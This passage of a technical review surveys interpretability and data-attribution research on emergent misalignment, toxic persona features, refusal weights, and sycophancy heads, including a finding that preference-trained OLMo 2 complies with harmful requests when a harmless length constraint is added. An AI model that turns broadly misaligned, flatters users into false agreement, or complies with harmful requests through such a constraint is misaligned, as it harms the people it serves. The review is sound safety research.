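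OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an interpretation of such a direction. The researchers looked for sparse autoencoder features that could steer the original model towards misalignment. The most effective feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data, and it also responded to jailbreaks that try to make the model play a different character. The researchers call it a "toxic persona" feature because it seems to represent a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. If training on bad code makes a model act more like such a character, its answers should change on many topics.

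*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open-weight models, including some for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates. These are behaviour-level explanations because they identify a direction or a persona but not the components that compute it.

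Li and colleagues doubt that there is one general direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from training on medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The format of the data seems to matter as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average.

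Li and colleagues also conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts generally received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When they instead told the original models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08.

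The −0.08 averages results that range from 0.69 in Gemma to −0.66 in Olmo. Olmo's correlation was just as strong as it was after training on insecure code (−0.65), so the test didn't distinguish a persona from emergent misalignment in that model. Fine-tuning could also make a persona more active on prompts that resemble the training data, which would produce the same pattern. The evidence against a single direction for all datasets is stronger than the evidence against personas.

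### Removing a persona subspace during training

If a persona already in the model causes the broad misbehaviour, keeping the model from using that persona during fine-tuning should prevent the misbehaviour. Nadaf tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. For each of four domains, Nadaf summarised these differences as a small set of directions, called a subspace. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

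Nadaf then ablated all the directions in the subspace at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice, and compared this with other interventions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace removed throughout training | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Subspace removed from the weight updates | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |
| Subspace added to the original model | up to 45.4% | none with a random vector |

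These results are strong evidence that the subspace can produce misalignment and that it existed in the model before fine-tuning. Removing the subspace only after training, while the model generated answers, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. By then, the model may have had other ways to produce the behaviour.

The second row of the table shows that blocking one direction in the weights does not block it in the activations. Even if training does not strengthen a matrix's weights along a direction, its output along that direction can still grow when earlier layers change its inputs. This probably explains why the intervention failed. Editing the weights after training also failed. In one test, the edited model became misaligned again at the same steering strength as the unedited one.

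The successful intervention also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it had learned. The share of answers that followed the narrow training fell from 0.902 to 0, so the experiment did not separate the narrow behaviour from the broad one. Nadaf cautions that both measures use the same alignment scores, so some of this drop is automatic. Removing the subspace may have prevented misalignment specifically, or it may have left the model unable to play a bad character at all.

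Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did separate the two behaviours, at least temporarily. They chose 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model with a penalty on changes to these features:

total loss = task loss + λ × sum of (change towards misalignment)²

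The penalty applies only to changes in the harmful direction. If a feature promotes misalignment and its activation rises from 1 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25λ, but if it falls to 0.5, the penalty is zero. With a suitable λ, the method reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data, while the models' performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to give bad advice in one domain without becoming broadly misaligned.

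After longer training, misalignment returned even under strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after layer 20, so changes to those layers were not needed to restore it. Replacing the layer-20 activations with those of the original model while the model wrote its answer eliminated the misalignment again. A new search found other features at layer 20 that could steer the behaviour, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. During the longer training, the model probably learned to use directions that the original 20 features didn't cover, since the penalty did not apply to them.

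Nadaf reports that when the whole subspace was removed, misalignment did not return after a second pass through the data. The two studies also used different models and blocked different directions, so they don't show that removal works better because it is stricter. The difference could equally well come from the subspace covering more of the relevant directions.

### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to represent different characters. They call this damage persona-model collapse. A model damaged in this way should play all characters more crudely, whereas a model whose assistant had only shifted towards a dark persona should still play other characters well.

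In one experiment, models answered 30 questions from a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, ten times per question. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest possible rating 19% of the time. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Answers also became less repeatable. Across four model families, a measure of this stability fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general. The models had no detectable loss of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still followed the answer format perfectly in a simple look-up task.

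Costa and Vicente also recorded Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 characters and measured how many directions the differences between them occupied. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. Variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 100/52, or about 1.9, because most of the variation lies along one direction. In the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. Moving every character equally far towards a dark persona can't explain this drop, because it would leave the ratio unchanged. However, the drop was only about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code in the last layer, and 0.52 points larger on average over all 94 layers. Each kind of code had only one training run.

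These results don't show that collapse causes misalignment. Nadaf's experiment suggests that collapse isn't required, since adding the persona subspace to an untouched model produced misaligned answers while at least 98% of responses stayed coherent. But Nadaf used a different model and didn't test whether the added subspace also made its characters cruder. Costa and Vicente accept that a persona shift and a collapse can happen together, and suggest repeating harmful fine-tuning with an added objective that preserves the original questionnaire answers. If the assistant still became misaligned while the characters remained distinct and stable, collapse would not be necessary.

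### Transplanting the weights behind refusal

Researchers can test more directly which trained weights matter for refusal by copying them into another model. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this in *Localizing Safety Alignment* with two pairs of models. They copied weights from RealSafe-R1-7B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and from saferlhf_ultra_sft into Llama-3.1-8B. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only the first had safety training. The test prompts were harmful requests that the first model refused and the second accepted. The table shows how many of 30 prompts the second model refused once it had the copied weights.

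| Prompt set | DeepSeek, attention weights | DeepSeek, MLP weights | Llama, attention weights | Llama, MLP weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
| SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 0 | 17 |

In a larger test with the DeepSeek model, replacing the MLP weights led to 61 refusals on 100 harmful prompts, while replacing the attention weights led to 8. Replacing the MLP weights also transferred mistaken refusals, which occurred on 33 of 100 harmless prompts selected in a similar way. MLP layers contain most of the weights in these models, so replacing them is a much larger change than replacing attention. Zong and colleagues did not compare equal numbers of weights.

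They then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. In the larger test, layers 8–11 were the most effective single block, producing 13 refusals. When they added blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, they chose layers 8–11 first in all six combinations of model and prompt set. The evidence for this is weak in Llama, where the block alone produced 2, 0 and 1 refusals on the three sets.

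A block's effect on refusal depends on which other blocks are transplanted with it, so no block accounts for a fixed share of refusals. On TwinPrompt, transplanting Llama's eight blocks one at a time produced 3 refusals in total, while transplanting them together produced 21. In the larger DeepSeek test, transplanting six blocks produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced this to 61.

Zong and colleagues say their method shows where information relevant to safety is stored, but not how the model computes with it. Weights from layers 8–11 might help the receiving model recognise harm, or they might change the input to later layers and so activate a refusal mechanism that the model already had. This could reconcile their result with the finding by Weng and colleagues that late MLP layers produce the words of a refusal. The transplant also doesn't show which of the tens of thousands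 of neurons in the four MLP layers matter or how they connect.

### Personas and circuits

A persona explanation and a circuit explanation can both be true of the same model. The persona may be a quantity in the residual stream, and the circuit may be the components that compute or use it. Haseeb and Tahir looked for some of these components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct they had trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

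Haseeb and Tahir copied each attention head's output from a trained version into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 along the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads tested, three were among the five that moved the activations furthest in all three versions. If each top five were chosen at random, all three would share about 0.001 heads on average. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with the original model's and measured how often the answers were misaligned.

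| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three common heads were also partly interchangeable between trained versions of the model. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the heads' outputs in one version with those from another, the heads kept on average 59% to 119% of their effect on which of two fixed answers the model was more likely to give.

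The selected heads clearly contribute to misalignment, but the study doesn't identify a complete circuit. It used only nine prompts for the final tests, did not trace edges, and did not show that these heads are enough to cause the behaviour. A head's output can also change because its input from earlier layers has changed, so the heads may pass on a change that training made elsewhere. The same heads may not matter after training on insecure code, because all three datasets consist of advice and insecure code produced a different direction in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

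An experiment could test whether the persona explanation and the attention-head explanation describe the same computation. In the model trained on financial advice, replacing five heads lowered misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5%. Researchers could keep those heads replaced and restore only the projection onto the misalignment direction, setting it at every token to its value in the trained model. If misalignment returned to about 50%, the persona would be a coarser description of what these heads contribute. If it stayed near 12.5%, the heads would affect the answers in a way the persona explanation leaves out. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran a similar test for refusal, but Haseeb and Tahir did not run one for emergent misalignment.

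## Tracing a known circuit to its training data

Haseeb and Tahir knew which data had changed the attention heads they studied, because they had chosen the fine-tuning datasets. After ordinary training, a researcher may know the component but not which training examples produced it. Removing each example in turn and retraining would show its effect, but would take far too much computation. Researchers instead estimate that effect with influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

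### What an influence function estimates

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to minimise J(θ), the average loss over all training examples. Changing the weight of one example z by a small amount ε means minimising J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead, where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. With N examples, adding a second copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing z to ε = −1/N.

At the original minimum, the gradient of J is zero. The extra term adds a gradient of ε∇L(z), so the parameters move by some amount Δθ. As they move, the gradient of J changes by about HΔθ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply J curves. The parameters settle where the two gradients cancel:

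HΔθ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

The inverse Hessian appears because the same push moves parameters a long way where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it curves steeply. To get the effect on some measurable quantity f, such as the probability of a refusal, we multiply by the gradient of f and divide by ε:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

In a model with two parameters, a and b, and J = 5a² + 0.5b², the curvature is 10 along a and 1 along b. If the loss on z is −2a − b, z pushes a up with a force of 2 and b with a force of 1. Per unit of ε, a rises by 2/10 = 0.2 and b by 1/1 = 1, so the influence of z on f = a + b is 1.2. Without the Hessian, we would get 2 + 1 = 3 and wrongly attribute most of the effect to a.

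### What EK-FAC does

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion rows and columns, which is too large to invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

EK-FAC first treats the layers as independent, which splits the matrix into one block per layer. These blocks are still too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. EK-FAC then uses an approximation from K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015). K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The block then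 becomes the Kronecker product of two matrices with only a million entries each, and it can be inverted by inverting each matrix separately.

These two matrices also define axes for the layer's weights. The eigenvalue correction, from *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018), keeps the axes but remeasures the curvature along each one, using the gradients of individual examples. EK-FAC can then divide by the curvature one axis at a time, as in the example with a and b.

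*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) checked these approximations against retraining in small networks that classify handwritten digits, not in language models. EK-FAC gave better influence estimates than K-FAC but worse than the full Hessian. Treating layers as independent reduced the accuracy of the estimates more in deeper networks.

Large networks also rarely reach an exact minimum, so researchers use a version of the Hessian without negative curvature and add a small constant to it. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), the result estimates how the model would change if it fitted z slightly better while a penalty kept its weights and outputs close to their current values, which is different from what the method was meant to estimate. Because this estimate is local, Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions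 to miss "the formation of complex circuits". They may therefore fail to explain where a circuit came from, and retraining is the only way to check whether the estimates are good enough.

### From the whole model to one head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted influence functions to single components and did run such retraining tests. They replace the usual f, the loss on a test text, with a probe function that measures how well one component does its job. They also compute every gradient, and the Hessian, over that component's weights only:

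influence on the component = −∇f_probe · H⁻¹∇L(z)

L(z) is the whole model's loss on the training example z. The gradient of L(z) with respect to one head's weights shows how training on z would change those weights.

The method (MDA) requires three choices, which the table shows for the two kinds of head in the induction circuit. A head's query and key weights determine which tokens it attends to, and its value and output weights determine what it copies from them.

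| Choice | Induction head | Previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring metric | Attention to the token that followed the same token earlier | Attention to the preceding token |
| Parameter subspace | Query, key, value and output weights | Query and key weights |
| Probe function | How much the head raises the score of the token to be copied, on repeated random sequences | Attention to the preceding token, on random sequences |

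The monitoring metric identifies the head and shows when it forms. In the 14-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues chose training steps 1,000 to 1,999 and scored all 1,024,000 text samples used in those steps. The public checkpoints were too far apart for this, so they trained the models again and saved checkpoints more often.

MDA leaves out indirect effects. An induction head uses information from a previous-token head, so a document might help the induction head by improving the previous-token head, but MDA would not count that influence. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but they argue that this would mix direct and indirect effects inseparably. MDA therefore traces the heads of a known circuit one at a time and does not trace the edges between them.

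### Tests by retraining

Chen and colleagues retrained four models from the Pythia family, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. In one set of runs, they effectively deleted the most influential samples by ignoring their gradients. In another, they inserted these samples a second time. They say the interventions covered at most 10% of samples, but their listed settings imply about 12% for duplicating the induction-head samples in the largest model. As a control, they deleted or inserted the same number of random samples.

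Deleting the influential samples delayed or weakened both kinds of head, and duplicating them made the heads form faster. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. These results are much stronger evidence than the scores alone, since the formula only estimates the effect of small changes. Basu, You and Feizi point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) that such estimates can be inaccurate when a researcher removes a large group of examples.

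For induction heads, the most influential samples were highly repetitive, as expected for heads that continue repeated sequences. They included LaTeX, XML files with long blocks of encoded data, computer code, and a meaningless text that repeats "Aczg". To test whether a simple search for repetition would do as well, Chen and colleagues built a control set with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences, similar entropy and similar sources. It helped less than the samples MDA had chosen. Samples selected with a probe that measured only where the head attends, and not what it copies, were also less effective.

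The influential samples affected how fast the heads formed more than whether they formed. Models with deleted or duplicated samples eventually reached similar scores, and the induction score still rose noticeably when Chen and colleagues masked 95% of the samples in the window. They conclude that induction heads arise from the training data as a whole, so their description of the samples as "necessary" is too strong. These results also suggest that filtering out the most influential data for an unwanted circuit might only delay it.

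In-context learning changed along with the induction heads. The models benefited less from earlier text when Chen and colleagues deleted influential samples, and more when they duplicated them. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. However, they intervened on the data and not on the heads, and they don't rule out that repetitive documents also train other components that help with in-context learning. A stricter test would duplicate the samples while keeping the induction heads ablated and check whether in-context learning still improved.

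Chen and colleagues also scored samples for induction heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Retraining these models would have been too expensive, so they only inspected the top samples, which contained lists of months with numbers, phrases that recur with small variations, and fragments of HTML. They did the same for two sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, one that responds to LaTeX formulas and one that responds to line breaks. The top samples for each feature contained the text it responds to. This is weak evidence about where the features come from, because a simple search for text that activates the LaTeX feature would also return LaTeX. The evidence from retraining therefore covers only models with up to 160 million parameters, about a tenth of the size of the smallest model in which Pandey looked for sycophancy heads.

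### Applying the method to sycophancy

MDA requires a component with known weights, a metric that shows when the component forms, and a differentiable probe with suitable prompts, but not a complete circuit. The researcher also needs the training data and checkpoints from the relevant period. For induction heads, the definition of the behaviour largely settles the choice of component, metric and probe, whereas for sycophancy each choice partly determines the result. Habibi and colleagues avoid choosing a component by tracing a fitted model of the behaviour.

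A researcher who wants to know which training examples taught a model to agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia must first choose which attention heads to trace. If Pandey's shared heads signal that the user is wrong, the examples that strengthened them may teach the model to recognise errors, and deleting those examples could make sycophancy worse. The opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B are better candidates, but tracing them would largely miss cases where the user only asks "are you sure?" If MLP layers produce part of the agreement, tracing heads alone will miss that part.

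A metric for sycophancy is harder to define than one for induction heads. The score Pandey uses to rank heads can grow during training just because a head's outputs become larger, so a rise in it wouldn't show that sycophancy was forming. One could instead track how much the model's agreement changes when each head is patched, but this only works once the model can answer the question.

It is also unclear which part of training to examine. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that induction and previous-token circuits formed within the first 0.3–2.1% of training in every set-up it tested. There is no comparable window for sycophancy. Pandey found that sycophancy and factual lying already shared 7 of their top 15 heads in an untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, so some of the structure arises before chat training. But chat training also strengthened the opinion heads in Llama, so the relevant examples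 could come from pretraining, chat training or both. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence functions to models trained in both stages, but a researcher would still have to determine when the heads acquired their role.

The probe function requires the most judgement. An obvious choice is how much the head raises the score of "yes" when the user is wrong. On its own, this would favour any training example that makes the model say "yes" more often, including examples in which the user is right. The researcher could subtract the same quantity for users who are right:

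f_probe = (push towards "yes" when the user is wrong) − (push towards "yes" when the user is right)

But this probe would also give a high score to a head that makes the model contradict correct users. It assumes, too, that the head writes directly to the output, as an induction head does. The opinion heads act mostly through later heads, so their direct contribution to "yes" may be close to zero. A better probe for them might measure how strongly they attend to the user's stated option, but that would show whether the model detects an opinion, not whether its answer follows it.

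The prompts matter for the same reason. Pandey's prompts are single trivia questions, so a probe built from them may be of little use for studying a model that gives in after several turns of pressure. Prompts about the quality of a user's poem would probably select yet another set of training examples. Two researchers could therefore apply MDA correctly to "sycophancy" in the same model and get different lists of training data.

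### When the component has backups

A further problem arises if the chosen head is one of several that can do the same job. Suppose heads A and B have strengths a and b, and the model's tendency to agree with mistaken users is a + b. Let the training loss be

J = 0.5(a + b − 1)² + 0.05(a² + b²)

The curvature is 1.1 along both a and b, and the cross term between them is 1. The cross term is large because both heads change the output in the same way. Hong and colleagues explain that such terms measure how similarly two groups of parameters affect a model's outputs. MDA applied to head A uses only A's curvature and ignores the cross term.

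The table compares three training examples that push on the heads with a force of 1 in the stated directions. The values are per unit of ε.

| Training example | Change in A, estimated from A alone | Change in A, estimated from both heads | Change in agreement (a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes A up and B up | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Pushes A up and B down | 0.91 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Pushes only B up | 0 | −4.76 | 0.48 |

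The first two examples get the same score when only head A is measured, although the second only shifts computation from head B to head A and leaves agreement unchanged. The third example increases agreement but scores zero. A developer who deleted the top-scoring examples would therefore remove some that don't affect agreement and miss some that increase it.

Chen and colleagues saw signs of such compensation in their largest retrained model, which has 160 million parameters. One head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. In the smallest model, the largest change was about 0.1, and the heads mostly changed in the same direction. A researcher who monitored only the weakened head in the largest model would have overestimated the effect on the model. This risk is probably greater for sycophancy in large models, where Pandey's shared heads appear to have backups.

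Backups are less of a problem for tracing if the same data trains all of them. In the 14-million-parameter model, the samples that Chen and colleagues selected for one induction head influenced the other induction heads about ten times as much as they influenced most other heads. Deleting or duplicating these samples changed the other induction heads too. Chen and colleagues also cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which found that structurally distinct circuits can implement one mechanism. If such circuits share training data, a single head can be a good enough starting point for finding the data behind the mechanism.

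Nobody has shown that this holds for sycophancy. One head might learn to agree from forum discussions in the pretraining data, and another from chat training in which raters preferred agreeable answers. Tracing only the first head would miss the second source. Computing influence over all known candidates together would help, but EK-FAC would still drop the cross terms between heads in different layers. The calculation also can't include a backup that nobody has found. A researcher could at least compare the most influential training examples for each candidate head, then retrain without them and measure how often the full model agrees with mistaken users.

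## Tracing a behaviour to its training data when no circuit is known

Researchers who can't identify the components behind a behaviour can instead trace a direction or a fitted model of the behaviour to the training data by scoring every training example. They usually test the scores by removing the top-ranked examples, retraining and checking whether the behaviour changes.

### A fitted model of refusal

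Habibi and colleagues call their method Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution (SMDA). They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and kept 75 of its 12,288 features, those whose average activation differed by more than 0.1 between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to predict the log-probability of "I can't" from the 75 activations:

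W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X has a row for each prompt and a column for each feature, Y contains the log-probabilities, and λ is the penalty strength. The target of the attribution is W, the list of 75 weights. Features with positive weights predict refusal, and those with negative weights predict compliance.

To score a training example, Habibi and colleagues take a single gradient step on it. They measure how the step changes the features' activations (ΔX) and the log-probabilities (ΔY) on the evaluation prompts, and work out the change in the weights:

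ΔW ≈ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ (ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY − ΔU W), with ΔU = ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX

With one feature, one prompt and no penalty, the weight is Y/X. If the activation is 2 and the log-probability is −4, the weight is −2. A step that raises the log-probability to −3 changes the weight to −1.5, and a step that instead raises the activation to 2.5 without changing the log-probability changes it to −1.6. Only the first step makes the model more likely to refuse, though both raise the weight and so seem to move the feature towards refusal. It therefore helps that SMDA reports the two pathways separately.

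Habibi and colleagues scored 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones. Training the model to refuse "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" moved a feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as one would expect. It also moved features for demeaning requests about protected groups towards refusal, and a feature for copyright permissions towards compliance. A developer who looked only at the refusal rate would not notice these side effects.

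### How much the fitted model explains

The regression's weights are worth tracing only if the regression describes what determines whether the language model refuses. The table shows how often the regression predicted this correctly.

| Evaluation prompts | Regression | Always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful, half of them refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |
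| Half harmful, half harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |

The last result is weaker than it looks because the regression is less accurate than a simple rule, even though its features were chosen to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The rule predicts refusal for every harmful prompt and compliance for every harmless one. It would be right about 81% of the time, since the model refused 62.7% of harmful prompts and answered 98.8% of harmless ones.

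The signs of the weights are also hard to interpret because the regression has no intercept. Activations are never negative and log-probabilities are never positive, so the regression needs negative weights just to match log-probabilities that are mostly low. It would predict certain refusal for a prompt that activated none of the 75 features. So it is unsurprising that nearly all the largest weights are negative, including those of features that respond to harmful content.

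Habibi and colleagues interpret some of the negative weights as gaps in the model's safety training. They have separate evidence for one such gap. The model refused only 32.0% of the 50 prompts that most strongly activated a feature for requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, compared with a baseline of 42.9%. But the largest positive weight usually belongs to a feature that correlates negatively with refusal, which they regard as an artefact of the penalty.

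With a surrogate this weak, attribution shows only which examples would change the surrogate. Habibi and colleagues accept that the method can miss examples that affect refusal through features outside the 75. SMDA's most direct evidence is ΔY, which comes from the language model and doesn't depend on the regression. The regression adds a breakdown by concept, which is only as reliable as the fit.

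They also retrained the model without examples that mainly affected an unintended feature, then had a judge model label answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table's figures for refusals of harmless prompts are derived from the precision they report.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
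| Flagged examples removed automatically | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Flagged examples removed after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

The gain of 4.5 points over full fine-tuning was nine answers in one training run. Automatic removal gained only one answer, so most of the improvement depended on the human reviewers. Habibi and colleagues did not try removing random examples, and the filtered sets had a different balance of refusals and helpful answers. If the reviewers mostly removed refusals, removing any refusals might have reduced mistaken refusals. The model without fine-tuning was the most accurate on this test, although the human-filtered model did better when Habibi and colleagues scored the probability of "I can't" (86.7% against 81.2%).

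### Influence on a direction

An influence function needs a quantity to trace, usually the model's loss on one answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, object that no single answer represents a trait such as sycophancy, and that the method tends to find training examples with similar wording. They instead trace the projection of an activation a(x) onto a direction v:

influence on v = −∇(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

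In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training text about legal terms and tax relief. Measuring influence on an "evil" direction instead linked it to text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two cheaper scores. They first treat H as the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the influence becomes −v · M∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The matrix M describes how far a weight change that alters the activation on the training example also alters it on the test prompt. They replace M with the identity as well, which leaves −v · ∇ₐL(z). The negative gradient points roughly from the model's own answer y′ towards the training answer y, so they substitute the difference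 between the two activations:

projection difference = v · [a(y) − a(y′)]

vector filter = v · a(y)

*Persona vectors* scored training data by projection difference, which is the projection of the training answer minus that of the answer the model would have given anyway. If both projections are 5, the vector filter scores the example 5, but the projection difference is 0. The second score is more sensible because training on the example would change the model little.

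Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations, but replacing M with the identity makes the strong assumption that whatever the model learns from the training example transfers fully to the test prompt. For emergent misalignment, where narrow training has broad effects, the extent of that transfer is what needs explaining.

For 1,000 training examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference took 142, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. The last two figures exclude the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider.

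To test the rankings, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, each made up of half benign and half bad examples. They then retrained it without the top-ranked examples, or on those examples alone. Removing these examples made the model's answers less "evil", and Concept Influence gave the best results on every dataset. Training on only the top 10–20% could make the model worse than training on everything. With insecure code, the "evil" score rose from about 1 to roughly 10 out of 100.

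The scores that take little compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. On a dataset of mistakes in school mathematics, the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples. One would expect the assumption of full transfer to cause the largest errors in cases like this, where the training data differs from the test questions.

Half of each dataset was deliberately bad, so the bad examples were easier to find than they would be in ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues therefore also tested OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training on all of the English conversations raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil"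 score of 0.8. The filtered set used far less data, but it lowered the "evil" score by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

### A harmful behaviour in real preference data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. They found that after preference training with DPO on 378,341 public pairs of answers, OLMo 2 7B sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless constraint, such as "no more than 50 words". It did so in 7.63% of answers, but almost never before preference training.

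They found the behaviour by clustering. For each prompt, they fed the answers from before and after preference training to the earlier model and took the difference between their average activations. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's average activations from the preferred answer's in the same way. They then grouped the prompts and pairs by the cosine similarity of these differences. One cluster linked harmful prompts to mislabelled pairs, in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

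For the attribution itself, they averaged the behaviour vectors from 150 prompts at layer 20 into one vector b, and scored each pair's vector d by

score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

Adding the vector b to the earlier model raised compliance from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with a constraint. It had little effect on harmful requests without a constraint, so the vector is fairly specific to the behaviour.

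Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their labels so that the rejected answer became the preferred one, and repeated the preference training. The table shows the rate of harmful answers, which was 7.63% with the original data.

| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
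| Gradient-based influence | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Activation vector | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Toxicity rated by a language model | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |

With the activation vector, removing 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by about 63% and switching them reduced it by 78%. These are the best results in the table, but the other two methods did better when only 3,000 pairs were removed. Scoring the complete dataset cost about $30 with the activation vector, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the toxicity ratings.

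Switching 30,000 random pairs reduced the behaviour by 35%, so much of the 78% reduction may not depend on the ranking. The rates after random removal range from 6.67% to 8.18%, which suggests that retraining alone can change the result by about a percentage point. The activation vector is clearly better than chance, but its advantage over the toxicity ratings (2.86% against 3.61%) could be noise.

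The pairs came from 20 language models, some of which supplied far more of the top-ranked pairs than others. Removing all pairs from the four most over-represented models reduced the rate of harmful answers to 2.33%. The rate fell to 1.17% with a variant that scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 separate vectors. Developers may find it more useful to know which source to drop than to have a list of individual pairs.

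### Web documents behind persona features

Persona features exist before fine-tuning, so Vetter and colleagues looked for their origin in pretraining text. They took 23 features that had caused misaligned answers when steered and ranked a million web documents by each feature's average activation, which amounts to a vector filter with the feature as the direction. The documents came from an open collection because the four models' pretraining data is not public.

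The top documents for some features were about villains, domination and control. Features for sarcasm responded to a mocking tone in texts on many subjects. Like the LaTeX documents in Pythia-70M, these texts are only weak evidence about what created the features, and Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational.

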